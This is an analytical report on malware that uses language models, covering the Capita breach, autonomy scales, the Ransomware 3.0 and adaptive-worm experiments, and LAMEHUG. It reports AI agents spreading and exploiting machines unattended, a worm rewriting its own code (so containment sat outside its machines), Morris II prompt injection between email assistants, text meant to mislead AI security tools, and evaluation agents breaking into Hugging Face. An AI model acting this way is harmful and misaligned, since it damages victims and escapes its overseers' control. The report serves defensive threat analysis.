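# Malware driven by language models, and what it implies for forecasts of offensive cyber capability

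## What is LLM-driven malware, and when is it autonomous?

Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer without its owner's consent. LLM-driven malware queries a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, during an attack and acts on the output. Its author therefore doesn't have to fix every instruction in advance, because the model can supply instructions for the particular machine the malware is running on. *AI Malware*, a survey by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, dates the appearance of such programs to the first half of 2025. Researchers usually discuss them alongside break-ins that an AI agent conducts from the attacker's own computers, because in both cases a model makes choices that a person or a fixed script would otherwise make.

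### An ordinary intrusion

Most of the vocabulary comes from intrusions that involve no AI, and a 2023 intrusion at Capita illustrates nearly all of it. Capita is a British outsourcing company whose work includes administering pension schemes. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarizes the case. The ICO's penalty notice gives many of the event times to the minute.

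At 07:52 on 22 March 2023 an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, probably from a web page that installed it without the employee noticing. This gave the attacker a foothold on one machine, with an ordinary user's permissions. The attacker then downloaded more malware, some of which opened a channel out of the network, known as command and control (C2). Malware on a victim's machine receives instructions through C2, and without it can do only what its author programmed in advance.

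About four and a half hours after the download, the attacker logged on to another machine with a domain administrator account, one of the most powerful kinds of account on a corporate network. The attacker then spent several days exploring the network, moving from one compromised machine to others, which is called lateral movement. On 29 March the attacker began sending data out over the C2 channel, and the next day sent out far more by another route. The stolen data came to nearly a terabyte and included the personal information of 6.6 million people. In the early hours of 31 March the attacker released ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key, and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts. The theft and the encryption were the payload, the part of an attack that does the harm once the attacker has reached a machine, and the earlier steps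 were preparation for it.

Capita's defenses raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of the download, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer, against a target of one hour. The ICO puts much of the blame on that delay and on weak control of administrator accounts. A considerably slower attacker would have got in too, so a report that AI makes attacks faster doesn't necessarily mean that more of them will succeed.

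A person or group steered the attack on Capita, but some malware needs no steering. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without a person launching each copy. Two worms of 2017 remain among the most destructive malware on record: WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage. Both exploited a flaw for which the vendor had released a patch months earlier, so neither depended on a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the vendor when attackers use it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that every traditional worm is built to exploit a fixed set of flaws, so patching those flaws has been enough to interrupt its spread.

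### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, runs it in a loop where the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The harness also gives the model its tools, memory and standing instructions.

The harness can make a large difference to what a model can do. Guan and colleagues worked with models small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI runs on. Such models have short memories and little specialist knowledge. They may lose a password or repeat something that has already failed. A harness can make up for much of this by keeping notes and supplying reference material at the right moment. The researchers hypothesize that small models did badly in earlier security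 tests mainly because they lacked information, and that the models' decision-making was already good enough. If they are right, we can't say whether a model can break into a network without specifying its harness.

It also matters where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines and receives every query over the internet under some account, so the provider can log the query, refuse it, slow the account down or close it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own hardware, where no provider can do these things. They have to supply the hardware, though, and if the model has to fit on one GPU, it will be weaker. Many companies also host open-weight models for others, and malware that reaches a model through such a company still depends on a provider that can cut it off.

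### Five things under one label

Headlines about "AI malware" cover at least five different things.

Some malware uses AI only as a lure. During the first half of 2026, criminals circulated fake installers for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers. According to Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), the installers delivered ordinary malware for stealing information and relaying traffic. These programs do real damage to the people who install them, but we learn nothing from them about what AI can do for an attacker, except that its brand names attract victims.

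AI-written malware is malware that a model helped to write but that uses no model when it runs. An example is FunkSec, a ransomware family that several research groups think an LLM partly wrote. AI may have made such a program cheaper or quicker to produce. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that the AI component "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". The program behaves like any other malware when it runs, and defenders can look for the same behavior.

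Model-calling malware queries a language model while it runs on a victim's machine, and the model's output is part of what executes. LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, is the standard example. It is an information stealer that queries a hosted model for commands to explore the infected computer.

In an agent-run intrusion, the model works from the attacker's side. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. According to Anthropic, Chinese state-backed operators used its coding agent, Claude Code, for most stages of their break-ins. This kind of intrusion doesn't require unusual malware on the victim's machines, so an investigator who examines only those machines might have trouble telling that an AI was involved.

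Finally, malware can bring its own model and run it on the machines it compromises. Guan and colleagues built a laboratory worm that does this, using the compromised machines' GPUs for its reasoning. This is strictly a variety of model-calling malware, but it deserves separate treatment because it removes the provider, the only party that could see the queries and stop them. Recorded Future's survey, which covers events up to November 2025, found no confirmed example outside the laboratory.

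The term "LLM-driven" should cover only the last three, because only in those does a model take part in the attack itself. The three also depend on different kinds of progress in AI. An agent-run intrusion can use the strongest hosted model the attacker can access. Malware that carries its own model is limited to what can run on a compromised machine, so its prospects depend on how good small open-weight models become.

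Security companies make these distinctions differently, and some hardly make them at all. Recorded Future counts as AI malware any malicious software whose development or runtime behavior depends on generative AI, which includes AI-written code but excludes malware that only uses AI as branding. Unit 42 deliberately used a broader definition and included cryptocurrency miners whose only link to AI was the word "ChatGPT" in a filename. Arctic Wolf put AI-generated code and programs that call a model at runtime into one set of files. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) gives the definition of "AI-integrated malware" used by Talos, Cisco's threat research group. That definition includes malware that merely targets AI systems, so a program that steals the passwords to someone's AI account could qualify. Because of these differences, one company's count cannot safely be compared with another's.

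### Autonomy, capability and harm

"Autonomous" is harder to define than "AI" because people use it for two properties, and a system can have one without the other. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is intended by its developers to work without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI tools for security work, classes a system that carries out predefined tasks with nobody present as merely automated. To count as autonomous, the system must also adapt to situations that nobody programmed it for.

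Nobody steered WannaCry's copies, so on the test of user involvement it was about as independent as software can be. This stretches the definition a little, since Feng and colleagues write about AI agents. On the test of adaptation WannaCry scores close to zero, because it could not infect a machine that lacked the flaws it was built to exploit. Worms ran without a human long before there were language models. The new development with LLMs would be malware that also changes its approach when the first attempt fails.

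Under either meaning, autonomy comes in degrees, and several papers have borrowed the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has six levels, from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (full autonomy). In *CAI Fluency*'s version, a Level 3 system can execute complete attack sequences in specific, well-defined scenarios. The levels are not comparable between sources. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive research systems at Level 3 of its own scale, and Recorded Future's Level 3, described below, refers to something different from both.

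These scales measure a system's autonomy separately from its capability. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). News coverage also tends to blur the distinction. In November 2025 Google described malware that alters its own behavior with a model's help as a "significant step towards more autonomous and adaptive malware". One of its examples was PROMPTFLUX, which asks a model to rewrite its source code. Google also said that PROMPTFLUX seemed to be in testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network, The Record reported.

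The harm an attack does is also separate from its autonomy. The offensive systems in *A Survey on Agentic Security* largely operate without human approval, but many of them run in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments with no real victims. In early 2023, a human-directed attack on Capita using conventional tools took the records of millions of people.

### Two schemes and one case

Recorded Future's attempt to put some order into this is the AI Malware Maturity Model, or AIM3, which has five levels.

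| Level | Definition | Example, as rated by Recorded Future |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Attackers, researchers or academics build prototypes and proofs of concept | PROMPTFLUX |
| 2. Adopting | Attackers use AI for familiar chores, such as writing phishing emails, researching targets and developing code | OSSTUN, a C2 framework that a state-sponsored group developed with Google's Gemini |
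| 3. Optimizing | AI becomes part of the attack chain, generating commands or adapting code in near real time | LAMEHUG |
| 4. Transforming | AI-first attack frameworks combine multi-step planning and tool use, with a human in the loop | The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed |
| 5. Scaling | Agents manage campaigns from end to end with no human oversight | None as of November 2025 |

The company placed the AI-enabled malware it saw in the first half of 2026 at Levels 1 to 3.

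AIM3 combines several criteria in one scale. Level 1 depends on how seriously anyone is using the malware, Level 3 depends on where the model sits in the attack, and Level 5 differs from Level 4 mostly in the absence of a human. PROMPTFLUX and LAMEHUG both query a hosted model as they run, but they are two levels apart because Recorded Future bases LAMEHUG's rating on its use by APT28, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. That is reasonable for telling a company what to worry about this year, but it makes AIM3 a poor measure of technical progress. Recorded Future gave PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, a Level 1 rating once it emerged that the program came from an academic paper. By that precedent, the worm that Guan and colleagues built would also be Level 1, although it spread for days with no human help.

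The espionage campaign falls in Level 4 rather than Level 5 because people still intervened at some decision points, doing about 10% of the work by the figure Recorded Future cites. That percentage gives little indication of which decisions people made, and this matters because someone who only picks the targets and approves the theft intervenes rarely but still runs the operation.

Talos's *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) argues that discussion of AI in attacks has focused on speed and scale, meaning quicker phishing lures and more variants of malicious code for less effort. In both, a human operator still directs the tools, chooses targets and guides what happens. Fetterman adds a third dimension, "effort displacement", in which an entire phase of the attack passes from the operator to the system. The operator's attention and working hours then no longer limit that phase. This also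 increases speed and scale further, since one person can leave many such systems running.

Fetterman introduces the idea with a Windows program that Talos named CLOSEDQUORUM. Once on a machine, it asks a panel of commercial models what to do next and acts on the answer, with no operator and no C2 server of the attacker's own. Under Fetterman's scheme, this is clearly complete displacement of the C2 phase, but AIM3's definitions could place it at three different levels. The lack of human oversight suggests Level 5, though the program handles only one part of an attack, not a whole campaign. It also fits Level 3, which describes a model choosing actions at runtime. However, Talos has not confirmed that anyone has deployed the program, and its analysts never saw the whole design run from start to finish because the publicly distributed build contained placeholder credentials. Recorded Future's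 own precedents would probably put it at Level 1 for those reasons.

Displacement also has gaps, the largest being that it doesn't measure how well the work is done. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that the models in CLOSEDQUORUM pick from a short menu, and that one item on it, "move", had no working function behind it in the sample Talos analyzed. Displacement also has no fixed unit. A "phase" might be a choice among a few kinds of theft, or it might be the week at Capita between the first administrator login and the first stolen file, when the attacker had to find out what was on an unfamiliar network and where the valuable data was. Handing that week's work to a machine would be a much larger change than handing over the choice of what to steal.

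ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of techniques that analysts use to describe attacks, does not record whether a person or a model chose a technique. A stolen password is categorized the same way in either case. Anthropic mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity onto ATT&CK and found a category for every one, but the catalogue had no entry for a model directing an attack and changing course without a human. Anthropic thinks this behavior distinguishes its most dangerous users.

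AIM3 and effort displacement also both assume there is an attacker. AIM3 grades the tools and methods of people experimenting with or mounting attacks, and effort displacement describes what an operator hands over. Neither clearly applies to a break-in that no operator ordered, such as the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Recorded Future cites the incident as proof that agents can discover a flaw and exploit it with limited human intervention.

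## What have laboratory prototypes shown?

Researchers built model-calling malware about two years before anyone found it outside a laboratory. In 2023 the security company HYAS demonstrated BlackMamba, a keylogger (a program that records what someone types). A language model wrote the keylogging code while the program was running. This showed that the idea could work. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ransomware 3.0* that HYAS did not evaluate BlackMamba's performance, so the demonstration does not show how often the model's code would have run correctly.

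Morris II, by Cohen and colleagues, is named after the Morris worm of 1988, but it is a piece of text, not a program. The text can induce an AI email assistant that reads it to pass it on in further messages, and the assistants that read those messages may do the same. The researchers also used it to extract personal data and send spam. According to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, they tested it only in a controlled environment and never on a publicly available email assistant, so we don't know whether it would have got past the checks in a commercial product. Guan and colleagues distinguish it from their own worm because the model in Morris II is the attack's target or the medium it travels through, not the attacker. It was still unknown whether a model could break into one machine after another.

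Later demonstrations extended the idea to AI coding assistants. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveys 36 incidents in which prompts performed the functions of malware. Only two had a command-and-control channel that ran through prompts alone. In some of the others, the prompt only provided initial access, and ordinary malware carried out the rest of the attack.

### Ransomware 3.0 and PromptLock

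Raz and colleagues at New York University (NYU) built a prototype that covers the last part of a ransomware attack and measured each step. Their program starts on a machine that an attacker has already infected. An open-weight model surveys the machine, picks out the valuable files, decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, writes the code to do it and composes a ransom note. The researchers fixed the order of these steps in advance. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, with ten sensitive files hidden among a few hundred ordinary ones.

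The models did well on the parts that resemble routine programming. They listed nearly all the files, succeeded at encryption in 85% of runs and at destruction in 95%, and produced a ransom note in every run. They were less reliable at stealing files, which the larger model did in 70% of runs and the smaller in 50%. Both were worse at judging which files mattered. On average, the larger model found 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%. Both found fewer than half on the industrial controller, where the important files aren't obviously private.

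The larger model often refused to read out the contents of private files, and on the company server that step succeeded in only one run in ten. Safety training can evidently obstruct an attack even when no provider is monitoring the model, though here it didn't stop the other steps. The smaller model refused nothing, but its encryption code was correct in only one of the eight runs where the code executed. Most of the errors were minor. Raz and colleagues say that in rare cases such an error could make the files impossible to recover, which would leave the criminal unable to restore them in return for a ransom.

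The prototype omitted most of the earlier steps in an attack. Raz and colleagues assumed the attacker already had access to a machine, and they left out gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and avoiding detection. At Capita, those earlier steps took a week. The model also ran on a machine with two large GPUs, separate from the victim's computer.

The prototype became famous as PromptLock, the name the security company ESET gave it after finding copies in August 2025 on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The NYU team had uploaded it during testing, and ESET did not know where it came from, as Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-powered ransomware* explains. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* recounts that analysts mistook the program for real malware.

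ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) described PromptLock from the start as a proof of concept that nobody had seen in an attack, while insisting that the threat it represented was "very real". A week later, ESET updated the post to say that the NYU team had been in touch. NYU says the program won't function outside a laboratory. The episode still shows that sample counts can mislead, because a file on VirusTotal looks much the same whether a criminal or a doctoral student uploaded it.

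### The adaptive worm

By 2026, researchers had separately shown a model running the payload on one infected machine, a prompt spreading between email assistants, AI agents breaking into machines across a network, and models copying themselves in benchmark tasks. Guan and colleagues asked whether these parts could be combined, so that a model could work out how to break into many different kinds of machine and the program it controlled could also copy itself onward without human direction. They also asked whether small, free models could do this, since earlier evaluations had rated such models too weak to be a serious threat.

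The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, called FakeCorp, to stand in for a company's network. It included Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and small connected devices such as a camera and a printer. They planted at least one weakness on every machine, choosing all of them from public lists of weaknesses that are common or that attackers exploit in practice. Some were documented software flaws, including the one WannaCry exploited. Others were setup or programming mistakes, such as default passwords or a service that anyone could use without logging in.

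The team did 15 runs, each of which began with a single copy of the worm and lasted seven days without human involvement. An open-weight language model published in 2025 chose the worm's actions. The team used the model without further training, and it fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers counted a result only when both the worm's logs and their own separate probes of the machines supported it. A log entry recording a success might have been wrong, because the worm had on several occasions rewritten its own code after a failed attempt. Because of this behavior, the team also assumed that the worm could disable anything inside a machine it controlled, so they put all the containment barriers outside the virtual machines.

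### How far it spread

The averages per run, with the percentages worked out from them, are as follows.

| Stage | Machines | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 94.8% | |
| Worm gained administrator-level access | 23.1 | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| Worm started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 61.8% | 88.3% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, and press coverage repeated the figure, including TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. But their own numbers give 70.0%, or 23.1 of 33 machines. The published figure is almost certainly the success rate among machines whose weakness the worm had identified, since 23.1 out of 31.3 is 73.8%. The 61.8% for replication, in the same sentence of the paper, is a share of the whole network. The three machines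 with the newest flaws don't explain the discrepancy, because the paper's appendix counts them among the 33. The error amounts to little more than one machine, but it makes the drop from exploitation to replication look like 12 percentage points when it was about 8.

The copies made further copies. Two of the 15 runs reached seven generations, the most in any run, and the average was about five.

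The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained administrator-level access in only 44%. In two thirds of the failures at the exploitation stage, the model chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty attack code, with mistakes in the syntax, the settings or the order of the steps. The worm got as far as it did because other copies could try again later. Failed attempts only delayed it, since nobody was monitoring FakeCorp.

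Success also depended on the type of weakness. The worm did best at raising its privileges on Linux machines, where 72% of attempts succeeded. For web applications, Windows privileges and stolen passwords, the rates ranged from 34% to 49%.

The experiment's main claim is that the worm adapts, and the best evidence is its success against weaknesses that weren't documented flaws. Someone has often already published attack code for a documented flaw, and the model then only has to make it work on the target machine. A mistake in one company's web application has no ready-made attack, so the model must work out what is wrong and write an attack for it. Averaged by machine, the worm succeeded in 52% of attempts on documented flaws and 55% on the other weaknesses. If the model had only been replaying known attacks, the second figure should have been much lower.

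How much of the spread depended on having a model is less clear. The experiment tested whether the worm could detect weaknesses, exploit them and replicate, not how a conventional worm with a large stock of ready-made attacks would have done on the same network. Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm would take a lot of engineering and would still miss weaknesses that vary from machine to machine. That's plausible, but a conventional worm can easily try default passwords or a well-known Windows flaw. FakeCorp had both, so a conventional worm would probably have compromised some of the 23 machines too.

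### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines (61%). This matters because a model that could exploit only the flaws in its training data would become less useful to an attacker every month.

The test network had no live internet connection, and the worm worked from published information that the researchers had made available to it. For two of the three flaws, that information included instructions for exploiting them. The worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those two flaws and 13 of 27 on the third. Some coverage made the worm sound more independent than it was. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, reported that it could read new advisories online in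 real time and figure out on its own how to exploit the flaws.

The test shows that a small model can, unattended, apply published attack instructions it has never seen to a particular machine. It doesn't show that the model could develop a working attack from only a description of a flaw, which is harder. The worm also didn't find any zero-days. Guan and colleagues point out that most real attacks don't need them, because attackers get in through unpatched known flaws and poor configuration. Attackers can also exploit known flaws quickly. Outside the lab, someone was exploiting one of these three within ten hours of its disclosure.

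### From FakeCorp to a real network

The experiment was easier for the worm than a real network would be in several ways, most of which Guan and colleagues acknowledge. For one, every machine was vulnerable. They write that their results describe the worm's ability to exploit realistic individual weaknesses, not its ability to find a few weak machines on a mostly well-protected network. If only a fifth of FakeCorp's machines had been vulnerable and the worm had still copied itself to 62% of those, it would have ended the week on about four machines. Even four may be too high, because many of the worm's failed diagnoses were of weaknesses that didn't exist, and a secure machine would have had no real ones for it to find.

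FakeCorp also had no antivirus, no active firewall and no endpoint detection software, which watches a machine for suspicious behavior. Every machine could reach every other, whereas many companies segment their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily get to the rest. On their laboratory's website, Guan and colleagues concede that "even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach". In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, said that only a perfectly secure system would be a defense, which is hard to square with the statement on the website.

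The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left consistent traces that monitoring could have picked up. A criminal would presumably try to conceal those traces, so the experiment understates what a determined attacker could build. It also overstates how easy the targets would be. We can't tell which effect is larger, because the experiment varied neither the worm's ability to hide nor the difficulty of the targets.

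Outside experts focused on the experiment's lack of defenders. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, told the Times that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behavior can set off alarms. The worm's results support this, since more than half of its attempts failed. Failed attempts had no consequences on FakeCorp, but each one could alert somebody on a monitored network, so the persistence the worm relied on in the experiment could expose it. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that monitoring, authentication barriers and other controls could dramatically change the outcome, but he still called the research an important warning sign.

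Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, was more alarmed. He told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos", the Anthropic model that the company had restricted two months earlier because of its hacking ability. He reasoned that Anthropic can restrict Mythos, but anyone can download the kind of model the worm used, and it "just sort of grinds relentlessly, looking for bugs". David Lie, a colleague of Papernot's at Toronto who gave feedback on the manuscript, called the work a wake-up call in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, and added that the same technology can help defenders find and fix the weaknesses. None of this really contradicts Lahav and O'Reilly, who are talking about what would happen once such a worm reached a defended network, while McGraw is talking about who could get hold of one.

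The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. It infected roughly three machines a day, slowing to two a day by the end of the week. Its early growth was linear, whereas a conventional worm usually spreads exponentially at first because every new copy adds to the rate of attack. In these runs all the copies shared a fixed supply of computing power, which may be why having more of them didn't speed up the spread.

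Five days is a long time for an attentive defender, but Capita took about half that long just to isolate one infected computer. The authors expect the five-day window to shrink as models and hardware become more efficient.

### Did the worm power itself?

The paper claims that the worm runs on stolen computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the worm spreads. FakeCorp had five machines designated as having GPUs. Running 15 copies of the network at once would have required 75 GPUs, and the team had 30. The researchers therefore pooled their GPUs outside the test networks, and every copy of the worm sent its queries there, so in those 15 runs the worm did not depend on anything it had captured.

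Guan and colleagues tested the capture of GPUs separately. They gave the worm administrator credentials for the five GPU machines, and it had to install and run the model there, then start a copy of itself that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Ordinary copying, without the model, succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts on the same machines. The researchers say the failures were mostly problems installing software that better engineering could fix. They also say that using the shared pool didn't inflate the overall success rates, although it may have made the spread faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one GPU.

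The 70% and 68.8% rates shouldn't be multiplied to estimate that the worm would turn about 48% of a network's GPU machines into working hosts for the model, because they come from different tests, and the second test started with access that the worm hadn't gained itself. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, sensibly advises against assuming, when combining results like these, that a success rate measured in one experiment carries over to another. Tests by Palisade Research give some independent support for the step of turning machines into hosts. AI agents in those tests hacked vulnerable machines, copied their own model's parameters across and started working replicas, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

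A real network may also lack suitable GPUs. The team used two models of GPU and says that chips of their classes have shipped in the millions, but these are concentrated in data centers, research clusters and some large companies. An ordinary office may have none. O'Reilly also pointed out that a worm of this kind has to move very large files across the network, and a security team could spot this unusual traffic. The traffic will become harder to spot as capable models get smaller.

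### Is it another WannaCry?

News stories compared the prototype with major worms of the past, but it differs from them in the exploits it uses. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that the main obstacle to another WannaCry or NotPetya is the scarcity of "elite exploits". An elite exploit works against widely used software, spreads without any action by a user and lets the attacker run code remotely with high privileges. The rest of such a worm is much easier to write. WannaCry and NotPetya had an elite exploit only because someone leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

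The Toronto worm doesn't need an elite exploit, because it can use a different ordinary weakness on each machine. If that worked at scale, Halstead and Righetti's bottleneck would matter much less. So far it has worked inside one badly neglected network, at a few machines a day, whereas WannaCry reached 150 countries. As tested, the Toronto worm is closer to an unattended intruder in a single company than to an internet-wide outbreak. The harm to that company would still be serious, but this is a different risk from the one Halstead and Righetti are estimating.

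Guan and colleagues answer objections like these by saying that the experiment's limits are those of this prototype, not of the kind of threat it represents. The faulty attack code, they say, reflects what a small model could do in 2025, and they expect that to improve. This seems to be a sound defense of the basic finding. One network is enough to prove that a small open-weight model can choose varied attacks and keep a worm spreading for a week, which it was reasonable to doubt before this experiment. The answer is a weaker defense of the claim of a "self-sustaining process", which depends on the worm copying itself faster than defenders remove it, because nobody was removing it in the experiment. We would learn far more about real networks by repeating the experiment with monitoring switched on and someone responding to the alerts than by running a better model on FakeCorp.

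### What the authors withheld

Guan and colleagues withheld information needed to reproduce their results, including the name of the model, much of the harness, various experimental details and the code. They say they are working with the University of Toronto on a process for vetting researchers who want access for defensive work. They plan to release the test network so that others can evaluate defenses on it. Before publication, they consulted several university offices and informed Canadian government bodies.

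Guan and colleagues argue that publishing is justified because criminals and states are probably working on the same thing, and defenders can't prepare for a threat they haven't heard of. Papernot said in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* (2026) that "it was imperative for us to understand this threat in a controlled, academic setting" before malicious actors did. Publishing could still help attackers, even without instructions, because they would learn that such a worm is possible and worth the effort. Guan and colleagues accept that their methods could help someone create malware, but judge that the benefits outweigh the risk. The university's announcement refers to what "highly skilled hackers" could do. That qualification is useful because a team of specialists built this worm, and the experiment did not test whether a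 novice could.

Because the researchers withheld the model's name and the harness, outsiders can't check how the model scores on standard tests of hacking ability, or whether a newer model of the same size would do better. They also can't tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the expertise that the researchers built into the harness. Anyone trying to extrapolate from the experiment would most want to know these two details, but they are also among the most useful to a would-be imitator.

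## Which malware found outside the laboratory consults a model while it runs?

Security companies and governments have documented at least six families of malware outside the laboratory that call a language model while running, starting with LAMEHUG in July 2025. Discovering a sample doesn't show that it was used against a victim, because anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, as the PromptLock episode showed. Some developers may upload unfinished malware to see whether antivirus products detect it. Of these six families, only LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT have appeared in confirmed operations.

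Much of the public record comes from Google. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five pieces of malware with new AI features: PromptLock (the university prototype), FRUITSHELL, PROMPTSTEAL (Google's name for LAMEHUG), PROMPTFLUX and QUIETVAULT. Google describes FRUITSHELL as containing text meant to mislead AI-based security tools and does not mention it querying a model. Google has since added HONESTCUE and published a long analysis of PROMPTSPY. Four of the six families can query Google's model, Gemini. Attackers may prefer Gemini, but Google is also unusually well placed to notice malware that uses it, so the list may well underrepresent malware that relies on other models.

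These programs weren't necessarily discovered in the order they were written. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes MalTerminal, a program that prompts GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. MalTerminal depends on an OpenAI service address that went out of use in early November 2023, so it is probably older than any of the six. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had deployed or sold it, and thinks it could be a proof of concept or a tool for authorized security testing.

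The table lists the six in the order in which they became public.

| Family | Who found it | What the model supplied or decided | What stayed fixed in the code | Confirmed use against real victims? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG (PROMPTSTEAL) | CERT-UA, July 2025; Google saw it in June | Commands for collecting system details and documents | The two tasks and the sending of the results | Yes, in Ukraine | Stole files; SSSCIP gives no totals |
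| PROMPTFLUX | Google, June 2025; published in November | New versions of the program's own code | A decoy installer and the attempts to spread | No, still in testing | None; could not compromise a victim |
| QUIETVAULT | Google; published in November 2025 | A search for further secrets on the machine | Theft of programmers' access tokens | Yes | Stole credentials; the model's share is unknown |
| HONESTCUE | Google, September 2025; published in February 2026 | Code to download and run other malware | The request to the model and the running of its code | No, probably a proof of concept | None known |
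| PROMPTSPY | ESET; fuller analysis by Google in May 2026 | Which taps and swipes to make on a phone | The available gestures, remote access and resistance to removal | Google reports none | None documented |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Talos, September 2026 | Which action to take next | The menu of actions | No | None; Talos saw no complete run |

### LAMEHUG

CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, received reports on 10 July 2025 of suspicious emails to executive government authorities. The senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the attachment contained LAMEHUG. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by CERT-UA's parent agency, the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP), links the campaign to APT28 with moderate confidence.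 CERT-UA did not explain the attribution, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the case, *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025).

LAMEHUG contained requests written in ordinary English, which it sent to an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, running on Hugging Face's servers. One request was for commands to record details of the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy documents from the folders where users usually keep them. The program ran whatever the model returned without checking it, then sent the results to a server the attackers controlled.

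Google Threat Intelligence Group describes LAMEHUG as the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. MITRE, the American research organization that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, also records that APT28 used it against targets in Ukraine. It's hard to tell how much the campaign achieved, because SSSCIP's announcement doesn't give the number of infected machines or stolen documents.

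### Would fixed commands have served as well?

Commands written in advance could almost certainly have done LAMEHUG's job. Windows has standard commands for listing a computer's hardware and copying files, and the folders that LAMEHUG searched exist on nearly every Windows machine. The requests that Google published contain no information about the infected computer, so the model could not adapt its commands to it. The developers had also set the model to vary its answers very little. *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, published by the security company xorlab and based on a 2025 conference talk by its researcher Candid Wüest, reports that the generated commands were identical in 99% of cases.

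Using a model also made LAMEHUG easier to break. Unlike malware with fixed commands, it had to reach Hugging Face with a valid key, the code that identifies a customer's account, before it could collect anything. SentinelLABS counted 284 different keys across the samples, all from a leak that dated back to 2023, and thinks the developers included so many in case some stopped working.

Concealment is a better reason to use the model. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that anyone scanning the file would find no code for stealing documents, because the model supplied it only when the program ran. More generally, SentinelLABS says defenders can't write a signature, a pattern for recognizing known malware, for instructions that aren't in the file and may change from run to run. But LAMEHUG's instructions hardly changed, and xorlab says signatures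 still worked. The file also had to contain its requests to the model and the keys, and SentinelLABS now finds new samples by searching for these. LAMEHUG may still have got past some defenses at first, when few people were looking for them. We would need detection rates from the first days of the campaign to know.

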